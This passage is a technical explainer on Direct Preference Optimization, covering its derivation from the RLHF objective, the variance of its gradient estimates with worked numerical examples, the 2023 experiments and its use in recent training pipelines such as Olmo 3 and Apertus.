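# Direct Preference Optimization and the Variance of Its Gradient Estimates

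## Learning from pairwise preferences, and the bias and variance of an estimate

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a method for training a language model on comparisons. Each training example has a prompt, two responses and a label marking the better one, and training raises the probability of the better response relative to the other. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), until then the leading way to fit a model to people's preferences. Like nearly all neural-network training, DPO proceeds in small steps, and it estimates the direction of each step from a small random sample of the data. The variance of these estimates is how much they scatter from sample to sample, and their bias is how far off they are on average. Researchers have since proposed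 many ways to reduce the bias or the variance, though these often take more computing time.

### The language model as a policy

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt and whatever text already follows it, the model outputs a probability for every possible next token. The probability of a whole response is the product of these token probabilities, as Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, set out. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ of $m$ tokens, taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

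$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \log \pi(y_j \mid x, y_{<j}),$$

where $y_{<j}$ stands for the tokens before the $j$-th. A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has probability 0.09 and log-probability −2.41. Long responses have very negative log-probabilities: 300 tokens at 0.5 each come to about −208. The sum involves no guesswork, though. One pass of the network over the prompt and response yields every term, so the log-probability of a given response is exact.

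The symbol $\pi$ comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how to learn actions from rewards. It denotes a policy, which is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) treats the prompt as the situation, the response as the action, and the language model as the policy.

Developers first pre-train the model on a large body of text, which for Llama 3 was more than 15 trillion tokens. The resulting model continues text fluently but often fails to do what a user asks. In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, people write good responses to a set of prompts, and training adjusts the model to raise the average log-probability of those responses. Good demonstrations are expensive, and for qualities such as tone or politeness no single response is the correct one. Judging between two responses is usually easier than writing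 an ideal one. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a student who asks how to email a professor about a late assignment. Most people could easily choose between a response that suggests an apology, a reason and a new deadline, and one that suggests saying "you were busy" and leaving the professor to deal with it.

### From comparisons to a reward

A prompt with two responses, one preferred and one rejected, is a preference pair. To learn from such pairs, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every response a numerical score, the reward $r(x,y)$, and makes the probability of a preference depend only on the gap between two rewards:

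$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred response (the winner) and $y_l$ the rejected one. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same amount to the rewards of all responses to a prompt leaves these probabilities unchanged, so comparisons can reveal only differences in reward.

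The Bradley-Terry formula can be derived by assuming that a person perceives each reward with a random disturbance and picks whichever response then looks better. The formula holds exactly if the disturbances are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve. The model therefore treats disagreement between people as noise. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, found that the labelers behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If every pair had the same reward gap, that rate would mean each labeler picked the higher-reward response about 84% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of roughly 1.6. Some of the disagreement is surely not noise, because the Bradley-Terry model assumes one reward function for everybody, and Liu and colleagues point out that annotators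 differ in their values and expertise as well as in their attention.

### The two-stage pipeline

Ouyang and colleagues started RLHF from a model fine-tuned on about 13,000 prompts and added two stages. In the first, they trained a reward model, a language model whose output layer produces a single number instead of token probabilities. Labelers ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs. Training minimized the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, which is small when the reward model scores the preferred response $y_w$ well above the other response, $y_l$. Because pairs from the same prompt overlap heavily, the reward model overfitted within a single pass when the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset. They therefore kept all the pairs from a prompt together as one training example.

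The second stage is reinforcement learning. The policy writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Left unchecked, this process drifts toward text that the reward model scores highly by mistake, because the reward model is accurate only for responses similar to those it has seen. The objective therefore includes a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model:

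$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big].$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$ over responses sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they separate. The coefficient $\beta$ scales the penalty, so a response ten times as probable under the policy as under the reference policy has its reward reduced by $2.3\beta$. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty also preserves variety, since without it the policy may collapse onto a few high-reward answers.

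Labelers preferred the responses of a 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT model, trained with this pipeline, to those of the original GPT-3 about 85% of the time. But the pipeline is cumbersome. Its usual algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), needs fresh responses throughout training and a value function, a learned prediction of future reward, to reduce the variance of its gradient estimates. Researchers disagree about whether that variance is a serious problem for language models. Zeng and colleagues cite work on a simpler algorithm, RLOO, for the view that it is too low to justify PPO's precautions. DPO avoids the question by replacing both stages with one loss on stored preference pairs, in which the policy's log-probabilities take the place of the reward model.

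### Stochastic gradient descent

Whichever loss is used, training minimizes it over billions of parameters. The gradient of the loss is a vector whose entries give the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter. Gradient descent repeatedly takes a small step against the gradient $g_t$, $\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, g_t$, where $\theta$ is the parameters and $\eta$ is the step size. Computing the gradient over the full dataset at every step would be far too slow, so stochastic gradient descent draws a random mini-batch of $B$ examples and averages their gradients. Most developers use AdamW, a variant that rescales each entry using its recent history but works from the same mini-batch averages.

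The mini-batch average $\hat g$ is an estimate of a target $\mu$, the gradient that one would ideally follow. Its bias is $\mathbb{E}[\hat g] - \mu$, the gap between its average value and the target. Its variance is the expected squared distance from its own average. For a vector, this equals the sum of the variances of the entries, or the trace of the covariance matrix, and Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Noisy Traces to Stable Gradients*, use this definition for preference training. The mean squared error combines the two:

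$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g - \mu\|^2 = \|\mathbb{E}[\hat g] - \mu\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g - \mathbb{E}[\hat g]\|^2,$$

that is, squared bias plus variance. No cross term appears, because deviations from an average themselves average to zero.

A model with a single parameter is enough to see the sizes involved. Suppose that half of all preference pairs contribute +1 to the gradient and half contribute −0.6. The true gradient is the mean, 0.2. Every pair lies 0.8 away from it, so the standard deviation is 0.8 and the variance 0.64. One pair alone points the wrong way half the time. Averaging over $B$ independent pairs divides the variance by $B$ and the standard deviation by $\sqrt{B}$, which gives the standard error of the estimate:

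| Pairs in the batch | Mean | Standard error | Chance of the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 50% |
| 16 | 0.2 | 0.2 | about 11% |
| 64 | 0.2 | 0.1 | under 2% |

With 16 pairs the noise is as large as the signal, and with 64 it is half as large. Sixteen is also the gradient noise scale in this example. The noise scale, which *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018) popularized and *OpenGNS* (2026) revisits, measures the noise-to-signal ratio of a gradient. With one parameter, it is the variance per pair divided by the squared mean, here 0.64/0.04 = 16. When the batch size equals the noise scale, a step achieves on average half the improvement that an exact gradient would allow, if the step size is the best one for that batch size. With 64 pairs, a step achieves 80% of that improvement, and larger batches add little.

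Dividing the variance by $B$ assumes that the examples in a batch are drawn independently. The 36 comparisons among nine responses to one prompt share that prompt and those responses, so they reduce the variance less than 36 unrelated comparisons would. When a batch is drawn without repetition from a finite dataset of $D$ examples, the factor $1/B$ becomes $1/B - 1/D$, which is zero when the batch is the whole dataset. But the dataset is itself only a sample of the preferences that people might have expressed, and increasing the batch size doesn't remove the error from that sampling.

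Noise in single steps is tolerable because it partly cancels over many steps. If the gradient in the example stayed the same for 1,000 steps of one pair each, the contributions would add up to 200 on average, with a standard deviation of only about 25. A larger batch reduces the noise per step, but *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) points out that the computation per step rises by the same factor as the variance falls. With a constant step size and a well-behaved (strongly convex) loss, stochastic gradient descent eventually keeps the loss, on average, above its minimum by an amount that grows with the step size and the variance. Dividing the step size by 16 reduces that gap about as much as multiplying the batch size by 16. Neural-network losses are not so well behaved, but the comparison gives a fair idea of how a variance-reduction method should be judged.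 It has to do better than a larger batch or smaller steps, which are always available.

Bias does not average out in this way. Suppose a developer caps every contribution in the example at 0.6 to reduce noise. Half the pairs now contribute +0.6 and half −0.6. The variance per pair falls from 0.64 to 0.36, but the mean falls from 0.2 to zero, so training on the capped gradients makes no progress, however many steps it takes. The capped estimate has a higher mean squared error than the original with 16 pairs (0.0625 against 0.04), but a lower one with a single pair (0.40 against 0.64), even though it is useless for training. Mean squared error is a reasonable guide to gradient quality, but a lower value does not guarantee a better model.

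### Two places where noise can enter

So far each pair has made a fixed contribution to the gradient. For some models the contribution of a given pair is itself random, because the software can only estimate it. The law of total variance separates the two sources. It states that the variance of a quantity equals the variance of its group averages plus the average variance within the groups. If each preference pair is a group and $g$ is the estimated gradient from one randomly drawn pair, then

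$$\mathrm{Var}(g) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[g \mid \text{pair}]\big)}_{\text{data noise}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(g \mid \text{pair})\big]}_{\text{evaluation noise}}.$$

Data noise comes from the random choice of pairs in the batch, while evaluation noise would remain even if the batch were fixed. Suppose that, in the running example, evaluating a pair adds an independent error with standard deviation 0.6. The variance per pair becomes 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. Averaging four evaluations of each pair cuts the second term to 0.09 and the total to 0.73, but further repetition can't bring the total below 0.64. If evaluations are the main constraint and pairs are plentiful, evaluating 64 different pairs once each gives a lower variance (0.016) than evaluating 16 pairs four times each (0.046).

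Masked diffusion models, which generate text by filling in blanked-out tokens, have evaluation noise. Their training loss depends on the number of blanks and their positions, and *Bringing Stability to Diffusion* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses the law of total variance to split the loss's variance into one term for each of these choices and one for the data. For models that write token by token, it finds only the data term. *LLaDA 1.5* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same conclusion for preference training, finding that the original form of DPO has no variance from estimating likelihoods. Ordinary DPO compares the log-probabilities of stored responses, and a token-by-token model computes these exactly, as a sum. Without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network in some training runs, two evaluations of the same pair with the same parameters give the same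 gradient, so all the variance in an ordinary DPO gradient is data noise.

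## The original Direct Preference Optimization method

The second stage of RLHF trains a policy to earn a high average reward without moving far from the reference policy. Researchers knew a formula for the best such policy well before 2023, but it contains a sum over every possible response, which makes it hard to use directly. Rafailov and colleagues solved the formula for the reward and substituted the result into the Bradley-Terry model, where the sum cancels. The resulting loss can be computed from only the log-probabilities of stored responses.

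### The best policy for a given reward

Both parts of the RLHF objective, the reward and the KL penalty, are averages over responses sampled from the policy, so for a single prompt they fit into one expectation:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[ r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \right].$$

Dividing by $\beta$ and reversing the sign turns this into a minimization. Because $r/\beta$ equals $\log e^{r/\beta}$, the reward can join the reference probability inside one logarithm:

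$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[ \log \pi(y\mid x) - \log\Big( e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x) \Big) \right].$$

This would be a KL divergence if the product in the second logarithm were a probability distribution. It isn't one, since its values over all responses do not add up to 1. Dividing by their total fixes that. The total is the partition function $Z(x)$, and the resulting distribution is $\pi^*$:

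$$Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The quantity to minimize is now $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, the reward and the reference policy, so changing $\pi$ does not affect it. The KL divergence is smallest when the two distributions are equal, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. This is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

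Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, with rewards 0, 1 and 2. The table gives their probabilities under the reference policy and under the best policy for three values of $\beta$.

| | A (reward 0) | B (reward 1) | C (reward 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Best policy, β = 10 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Best policy, β = 1 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
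| Best policy, β = 0.1 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | over 0.999 |

A large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to the reference policy, while a small $\beta$ lets the policy put nearly all its probability on the responses with the highest reward. Whether a given $\beta$ is large depends on the scale of the rewards, since only the ratio $r/\beta$ enters the formula.

$Z(x)$ is a sum with one term for each possible response, so it is easy to compute when there are only three. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has $10^{100}$ possible responses of 20 tokens, which is far too many to sum over.

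### Expressing the reward through the policy

Taking logarithms of the formula for $\pi^*$ and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy that is best for it:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

In the three-response example with $\beta = 1$, the log-ratios of B and C are −0.027 and 0.973, and $\log Z$ is 1.027. Adding $\log Z$ to each log-ratio gives 1 and 2, the original rewards of B and C.

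The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ is still unknown for a real model, but it is the same for every response to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Substituting the expression for each reward therefore removes it:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\left( \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)} \right).$$

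For C against B, the difference in log-ratios is 0.973 + 0.027 = 1, which is the true reward gap, and the calculation does not use $Z$.

Rafailov and colleagues proved that restricting rewards to the form $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ loses no generality, as long as the reference policy gives every response a positive probability. Reward functions that differ only by an amount that depends only on the prompt imply the same preferences and the same best policy, so they are interchangeable. Each family of interchangeable reward functions contains exactly one of this form. However, the proof lets $\pi$ be any distribution, and a network with a limited number of parameters may be unable to represent the required one, a problem called misspecification.

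### The loss

The remaining step is ordinary maximum likelihood. The trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ takes the place of the unknown $\pi^*$, and training adjusts its parameters $\theta$ to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. With the implicit reward $\hat r_\theta$ and the margin $\Delta_\theta$ defined as

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\; -\; \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big], \qquad \Delta_\theta = \hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l),$$

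the DPO loss is the average over preference pairs of

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\Delta_\theta).$$

The DPO loss has the same form as the loss for training a reward model in the two-stage pipeline, except that the reward comes from the policy's own log-probabilities, which is why the paper is subtitled "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". If the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the data are unlimited and the policy is flexible enough, minimizing the loss leads to the same policy as a perfect reward model followed by perfect reinforcement learning. The derivation also works for rankings of more than two responses, because $Z(x)$ cancels there too.

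The KL constraint is implicit in the log-ratios (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*), so the loss has no separate penalty for leaving the reference policy. With $\beta = 0.1$, the log-ratios of the two responses must differ by 10 to produce a margin of 1, whereas with $\beta = 0.5$ a difference of 2 is enough. A larger $\beta$ therefore lets the policy fit the preference data while moving less from the reference policy. Lambert points out in *Lecture 6* of his RLHF course that the data and $\beta$ fix the final distance in advance. Online reinforcement learning, by contrast, measures the penalty on newly generated responses, and some developers adjust the penalty's strength during the run.

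In Rafailov and colleagues' procedure, the reference policy generates two responses to each prompt and people label the better one. In practice, developers often reuse public datasets whose responses came from another model. If that model is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning the starting model on the preferred responses and using the result as the reference policy, so that the stored responses are at least fairly typical of it. Each pair requires four log-probabilities, two from the policy and two from the reference policy. Because the reference policy is frozen, developers can compute its log-probabilities once and store them, which Lambert estimates cuts peak memory by about half. The loss takes a few lines of code, and training does not require generating text. The default settings in 2023 were $\beta = 0.1$, batches of 64 pairs and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$.

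### The gradient

The derivative of $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$ with respect to $\Delta$ is $-\sigma(-\Delta)$. The margin itself depends on the parameters only through the policy's two log-probabilities, since those of the reference policy are constants. The chain rule then gives the gradient for one pair:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\; \underbrace{\sigma(-\Delta_\theta)}_{\text{weight}}\; \underbrace{\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]}_{\text{direction}}.$$

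The weight is a single number between 0 and 1. It is 0.95 when the margin is −3, meaning that the implicit rewards put the pair firmly in the wrong order, 0.5 when the margin is zero, and 0.05 when the margin is 3. Training thus concentrates on pairs that the policy gets wrong and nearly ignores those it already orders correctly by a wide margin. (The appendix of the 2023 paper prints the weight with the sign of the margin reversed, which would do the opposite. The gradient in the main text is correct.)

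The direction is a vector with one entry for each of the model's parameters, of which there are often billions. A small step along it widens the gap between the two log-probabilities. The reference policy does not appear in the direction, so it affects a DPO update only through the weight.

### One pair worked through

Suppose the preferred response in a pair was much less likely than the rejected one under the reference policy, some training has already taken place, and the coefficient $\beta$ is 0.1.

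| | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the reference policy | −50 | −40 |
| Log-probability under the policy | −48 | −41 |
| Log-ratio | 2 | −1 |
| Implicit reward | 0.2 | −0.1 |

The margin is 0.2 − (−0.1) = 0.3. Since $\sigma(0.3) = 0.574$, the loss is $-\log 0.574 = 0.554$, and the weight is $\sigma(-0.3) = 0.426$. When training began, the policy was identical to the reference policy, so the margin was 0, the loss 0.693 and the weight 0.5. The weight has fallen because the margin has grown. The direction is now multiplied by $\beta$ times the weight, or 0.0426, compared with 0.05 at the start.

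But the rejected response is still about 1,100 times as probable as the preferred one under the policy, because their log-probabilities differ by 7 ($e^7 \approx 1{,}100$). Under the reference policy, the ratio was about 22,000. The 57.4% is the implicit reward model's predicted probability that a labeler would choose the preferred response, not the probability that the policy would write it. The two responses would become equally likely under the policy at a margin of 1, where the loss is 0.313 and the weight is 0.269.

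DPO's loss depends only on the difference between how much the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses have changed from the reference policy. Log-probabilities of −53 and −46 would also give a margin of 0.3 and a loss of 0.554, even though the preferred response would be less likely than before training.

### Why the implicit reward needs no baseline

Rafailov and colleagues also used their framework to explain why reinforcement learning on language models can be unstable. Methods such as PPO estimate the gradient of the average reward from responses that the policy has just sampled. The simplest method of this kind, REINFORCE, rests on the identity

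$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big],$$

so each sampled response contributes its log-probability gradient multiplied by its reward. The trouble is that the size of the reward matters here, whereas only differences in reward should. If every response earns about 10, every sampled response produces a strong push to make it more likely, and the useful signal lies in small differences between large pushes.

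The standard way to reduce the variance is to subtract a baseline, a number that doesn't depend on which response the policy sampled. This can change the variance enormously, but it leaves the mean of the estimate unchanged. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that the average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ over the policy's own samples is zero, because the probabilities always add up to 1, so a constant multiple of it also averages to zero.

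Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, each with probability 0.5, and the model has one parameter. Increasing the parameter raises the log-probability of the first response at a rate of 0.5 and lowers that of the second at the same rate. If the rewards are 11 and 10, sampling the first response gives a gradient estimate of 5.5, and sampling the second gives −5. The mean is 0.25 and the variance is about 27.6, so almost all of a single estimate is noise. Subtracting a baseline of 10.5 changes the rewards to 0.5 and −0.5. Both samples then give an estimate of 0.25, so the variance is zero.

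The partition function supplies a baseline of this kind. Written as a KL divergence from $\pi^*$, the RLHF objective is the average of

$$r(x,y) - \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The middle term does not affect which policy is best, but Rafailov and colleagues argue that without it the policy gradient could have high variance. In the two-response example, with $\beta = 1$ and a policy that still equals the reference policy, $\beta\log Z$ is 10.62, and subtracting it reduces the variance from 27.6 to about 0.004. Since nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real model, PPO uses a learned value function instead, which can be difficult to train. Some earlier pipelines subtracted the reward of a human-written response, which is a one-sample estimate of the term. DPO avoids the issue because its implicit reward already subtracts the term. For the best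 policy, $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ equals $r - \beta\log Z$.

This argument is sound for rewards in reinforcement learning, but it does not show that DPO has low gradient variance. DPO never multiplies a reward by the log-probability gradient of a freshly sampled response, so it has no use for a baseline. Shen and colleagues place it outside the policy-gradient family because it replaces the expected-reward objective with one built from preference data. Anything that the two responses in a pair share through their prompt cancels, but differences between pairs remain and determine how noisy a mini-batch gradient is. The 2023 paper does not measure gradient variance for either DPO or PPO.

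### The experiments of 2023

The first experiment used a task in which the true reward was known, because a sentiment classifier supplied it and scored positive text highly. Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-large on film reviews and had it continue reviews from their opening words. The model wrote four continuations for each of 25,000 openings. Comparing every pair of continuations gave six preference pairs per opening, or 150,000 in total.

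The team then made 22 training runs across several methods, varying how tightly each run held the policy to the reference policy. For DPO, $\beta$ ranged from 0.05 to 5. Every 100 steps they recorded both the average reward and the KL divergence from the reference policy, because a policy can get more reward by drifting further. DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of divergence. It even beat a version of PPO that had access to the true reward, so errors in a learned reward model can't explain the gap. Both methods had the same objective, and DPO optimized it better on this task. The plot doesn't show how much of the difference comes from PPO's variance and how much from its tuning or implementation.

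The second task was to summarize Reddit posts, starting from a fine-tuned version of the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J. GPT-4 judged each summary against one written by a person. At a sampling temperature of 0, where the model always picks its most probable next token, DPO's summaries won about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO. As the temperature rose, PPO's results deteriorated much more than DPO's, at worst to the level of the original GPT-J. The team barely tuned $\beta$, which they set to 0.5 for this task. On news articles, which the preference data did not include, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO won 26%.

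People also compared the two methods directly and preferred DPO's summary to PPO's 58% of the time. With 272 responses, the standard error is about 3 percentage points if the judgments were independent, so DPO probably has a real but modest advantage. GPT-4's preference in the same comparison depended on the prompt. It chose DPO's summary 47% of the time when asked only which summary better covered the important points, and 54% of the time when the prompt also asked for concision. The main results use the second prompt because GPT-4 otherwise favored longer and more repetitive summaries than people did.

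For dialogue, the team trained Pythia-2.8B on a dataset of 170,000 conversations released by Anthropic. DPO was the only computationally efficient method whose responses beat the preferred responses in the dataset. It roughly matched a compute-intensive method that generates 128 responses and keeps the one a reward model scores highest. The team did not properly compare DPO with PPO on this task, because the publicly available PPO model they tried did no better than the base model.

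The paper's evidence on the weight in the gradient is more limited. Rafailov and colleagues report that a naive version of the method without the weight can make the language model degenerate, and they illustrate this with summaries that repeat the word "when" dozens of times. These samples come from a baseline called unlikelihood training, which raises $\log\pi_\theta(y_w)$ and lowers $\log\pi_\theta(y_l)$, with an adjustable coefficient on the second term. When that coefficient is 1, the update is DPO's direction with a constant weight. Because a log-probability has no lower limit, training can keep reducing the rejected response's probability indefinitely, and the baseline has no reference policy to limit this. In DPO, the weight shrinks toward zero as the margin grows. The samples show that the push against rejected responses must be limited somehow, but Rafailov and colleagues didn't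 test whether the sigmoid limits it better than another decreasing function would.

### DPO in current training pipelines

According to Lambert, researchers took until about the autumn of 2023 to find data and settings that worked well for DPO, after which openly released models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 made it popular. Most developers now use a strong language model instead of people to label the pairs. DPO has also become one of several training stages, usually alongside reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each response, for example by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution.

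*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the Allen Institute for AI's fully open models, describes one such pipeline in detail. The "Think" models, which write out their reasoning before answering, go through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then RLVR. To build preference pairs, the developers took the preferred response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and the rejected one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, without using a judge. They did this on the idea that the gap in quality between the two responses matters more than the quality of either.

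A test on a 7-billion-parameter development model supports this. Further supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone reduced its average score on ten benchmarks from 70.3 to 64.5, probably because the model had already learned from better examples. DPO on the same responses, paired with the weak ones, raised the average to 72.9, so the model learned something from the contrast that it could not learn by imitating the preferred responses.

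*Olmo 3* also compares DPO with reinforcement learning from the same starting point. Fine-tuning alone gave an average score of 70.1, adding DPO gave 72.7, adding RLVR instead gave 71.9, and adding DPO followed by RLVR gave 74.1. Each result comes from a single training run. The reported spreads across repeated evaluations suggest that evaluation noise in the average is only about 0.2 points, but repeating the training could produce larger differences. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions such as length limits, the score fell from 77.9 to 75.9 after DPO, and RLVR then raised it to 82.3.

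DPO is appealing in such a pipeline partly because it takes less compute. The RLVR stage for the 32-billion-parameter model used 20 machines to generate responses and eight to train, and the training machines spent three quarters of their time waiting. DPO on stored pairs avoids this wait because it doesn't generate responses during training.

The Swiss public project Apertus reverses the order and applies DPO after reinforcement learning. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes two forms of DPO. Offline DPO is the original method, which the team applied to about 246,000 pairs. A pool of 24 models wrote the responses, a large Qwen3 model scored them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt formed a pair. Online DPO uses the same loss, but the current policy writes new responses for every batch, 12 per prompt for the 8-billion-parameter model, and a judge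 model picks the best and worst. The team used only online DPO for the smaller model. With the 70-billion-parameter model, online DPO alone led to short, brittle responses, so the team added an offline stage before it.

The offline stage used a $\beta$ of 25 rather than the usual 0.1 because it applied length normalization, a common modification that divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the response. For responses of 250 tokens, a $\beta$ of 25 with length normalization is equivalent to 0.1 without it, since 25/250 = 0.1.

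On the project's development benchmarks, the DPO stage raised the average from 49.3% to 54.8% for the smaller model and from 55.3% to 61.2% for the larger one. Xu and colleagues also ran several alternatives on the 8-billion-parameter model from the same fine-tuned starting point and measured instruction following on IFEval and on Multi-IF, a similar test with conversations of several turns:

| Training after supervised fine-tuning | IFEval | Multi-IF |
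|---|---|---|
| None | 80.2 | 74.0 |
| Offline DPO | 80.0 | 77.2 |
| Online DPO | 86.1 | 81.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 85.8 | 83.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, then online DPO | 89.6 | 84.5 |

Online DPO did about as well as reinforcement learning that used exact checks of whether the instructions were followed, although online DPO's judge had no such checks. Offline DPO helped much less. Besides being less fresh, the offline responses came from other models, and a different judge scored them. Even so, the results differed strikingly depending on where the pairs came from, although the loss was the same.

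Smaller projects use DPO at different stages of training. *Limite 1B* (2026) trains a model with about a billion parameters to imitate a larger teacher model, then runs one pass of offline, length-normalized DPO, and leaves reinforcement learning for later. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) puts DPO last, after five rounds of reinforcement learning. This final stage uses only about 1,000 pairs in batches of 32, or roughly 31 updates, to teach the model how to handle injected instructions. It comes last so that general training cannot erode what it teaches. Lambert lists further users from 2025, including SmolLM 3, Liquid AI's LFM2 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3, which combined DPO with a second preference loss.

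Other developers use reinforcement learning instead, most often group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a variant. GRPO samples several responses to each prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline, so it needs no learned value function. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek trained separate expert models for areas such as mathematics and coding with supervised fine-tuning and GRPO. It then combined their skills in one model through on-policy distillation, in which that model writes responses and learns to match the experts' token probabilities on them. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a GRPO variant that uses only program-checked rewards, to avoid a learned reward model "whose noise could dominate the gradient signal". DPO also avoids a separate reward model, but in a different way. The Trinity Large model in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) had supervised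 fine-tuning and only a short stage of reinforcement learning, because pre-training had taken up most of the available computing time.

Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, considers DPO a path to a solid model but not to the best one. He thinks it helps most in pipelines that learn from many different teacher models, such as Olmo's, and that most large laboratories have the engineers to run methods that can produce better models. He attributes DPO's limitation to its fixed dataset, which restricts what the policy can learn. The Apertus results also suggest this, since DPO came close to reinforcement learning once the policy wrote its own responses. But this online form of DPO is much more complicated than the original method. For the 70-billion-parameter model, it took 144 machines, including 16 just to judge the responses.

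## Noise from the choice of preference pairs in a batch

The models discussed so far are autoregressive, which means they generate one token at a time. For these models, the only randomness in an ordinary DPO gradient comes from the choice of pairs for the batch. Developers can reduce this noise by averaging over larger batches, or they can order, select or reweight the pairs. Ordering, selecting and reweighting usually change the average gradient as well as its variance, so a method that appears to reduce noise may actually change what the model learns.

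### The variance of weight times direction

Each pair contributes $-\beta w g$ to the gradient, where $w$ is the weight $\sigma(-\Delta_\theta)$ and $g$ is the direction. Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, split the variance of a batch gradient into one part for each factor. If $w$ and $g$ are independent of each other, a batch of $B$ independent pairs has the variance

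$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat g) = \frac{\beta^2}{B}\Big( \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[w]^2\,\mathrm{Var}(g)}_{\text{directional variance}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(w)\,\mathbb{E}\|g\|^2}_{\text{weighting variance}} \Big).$$

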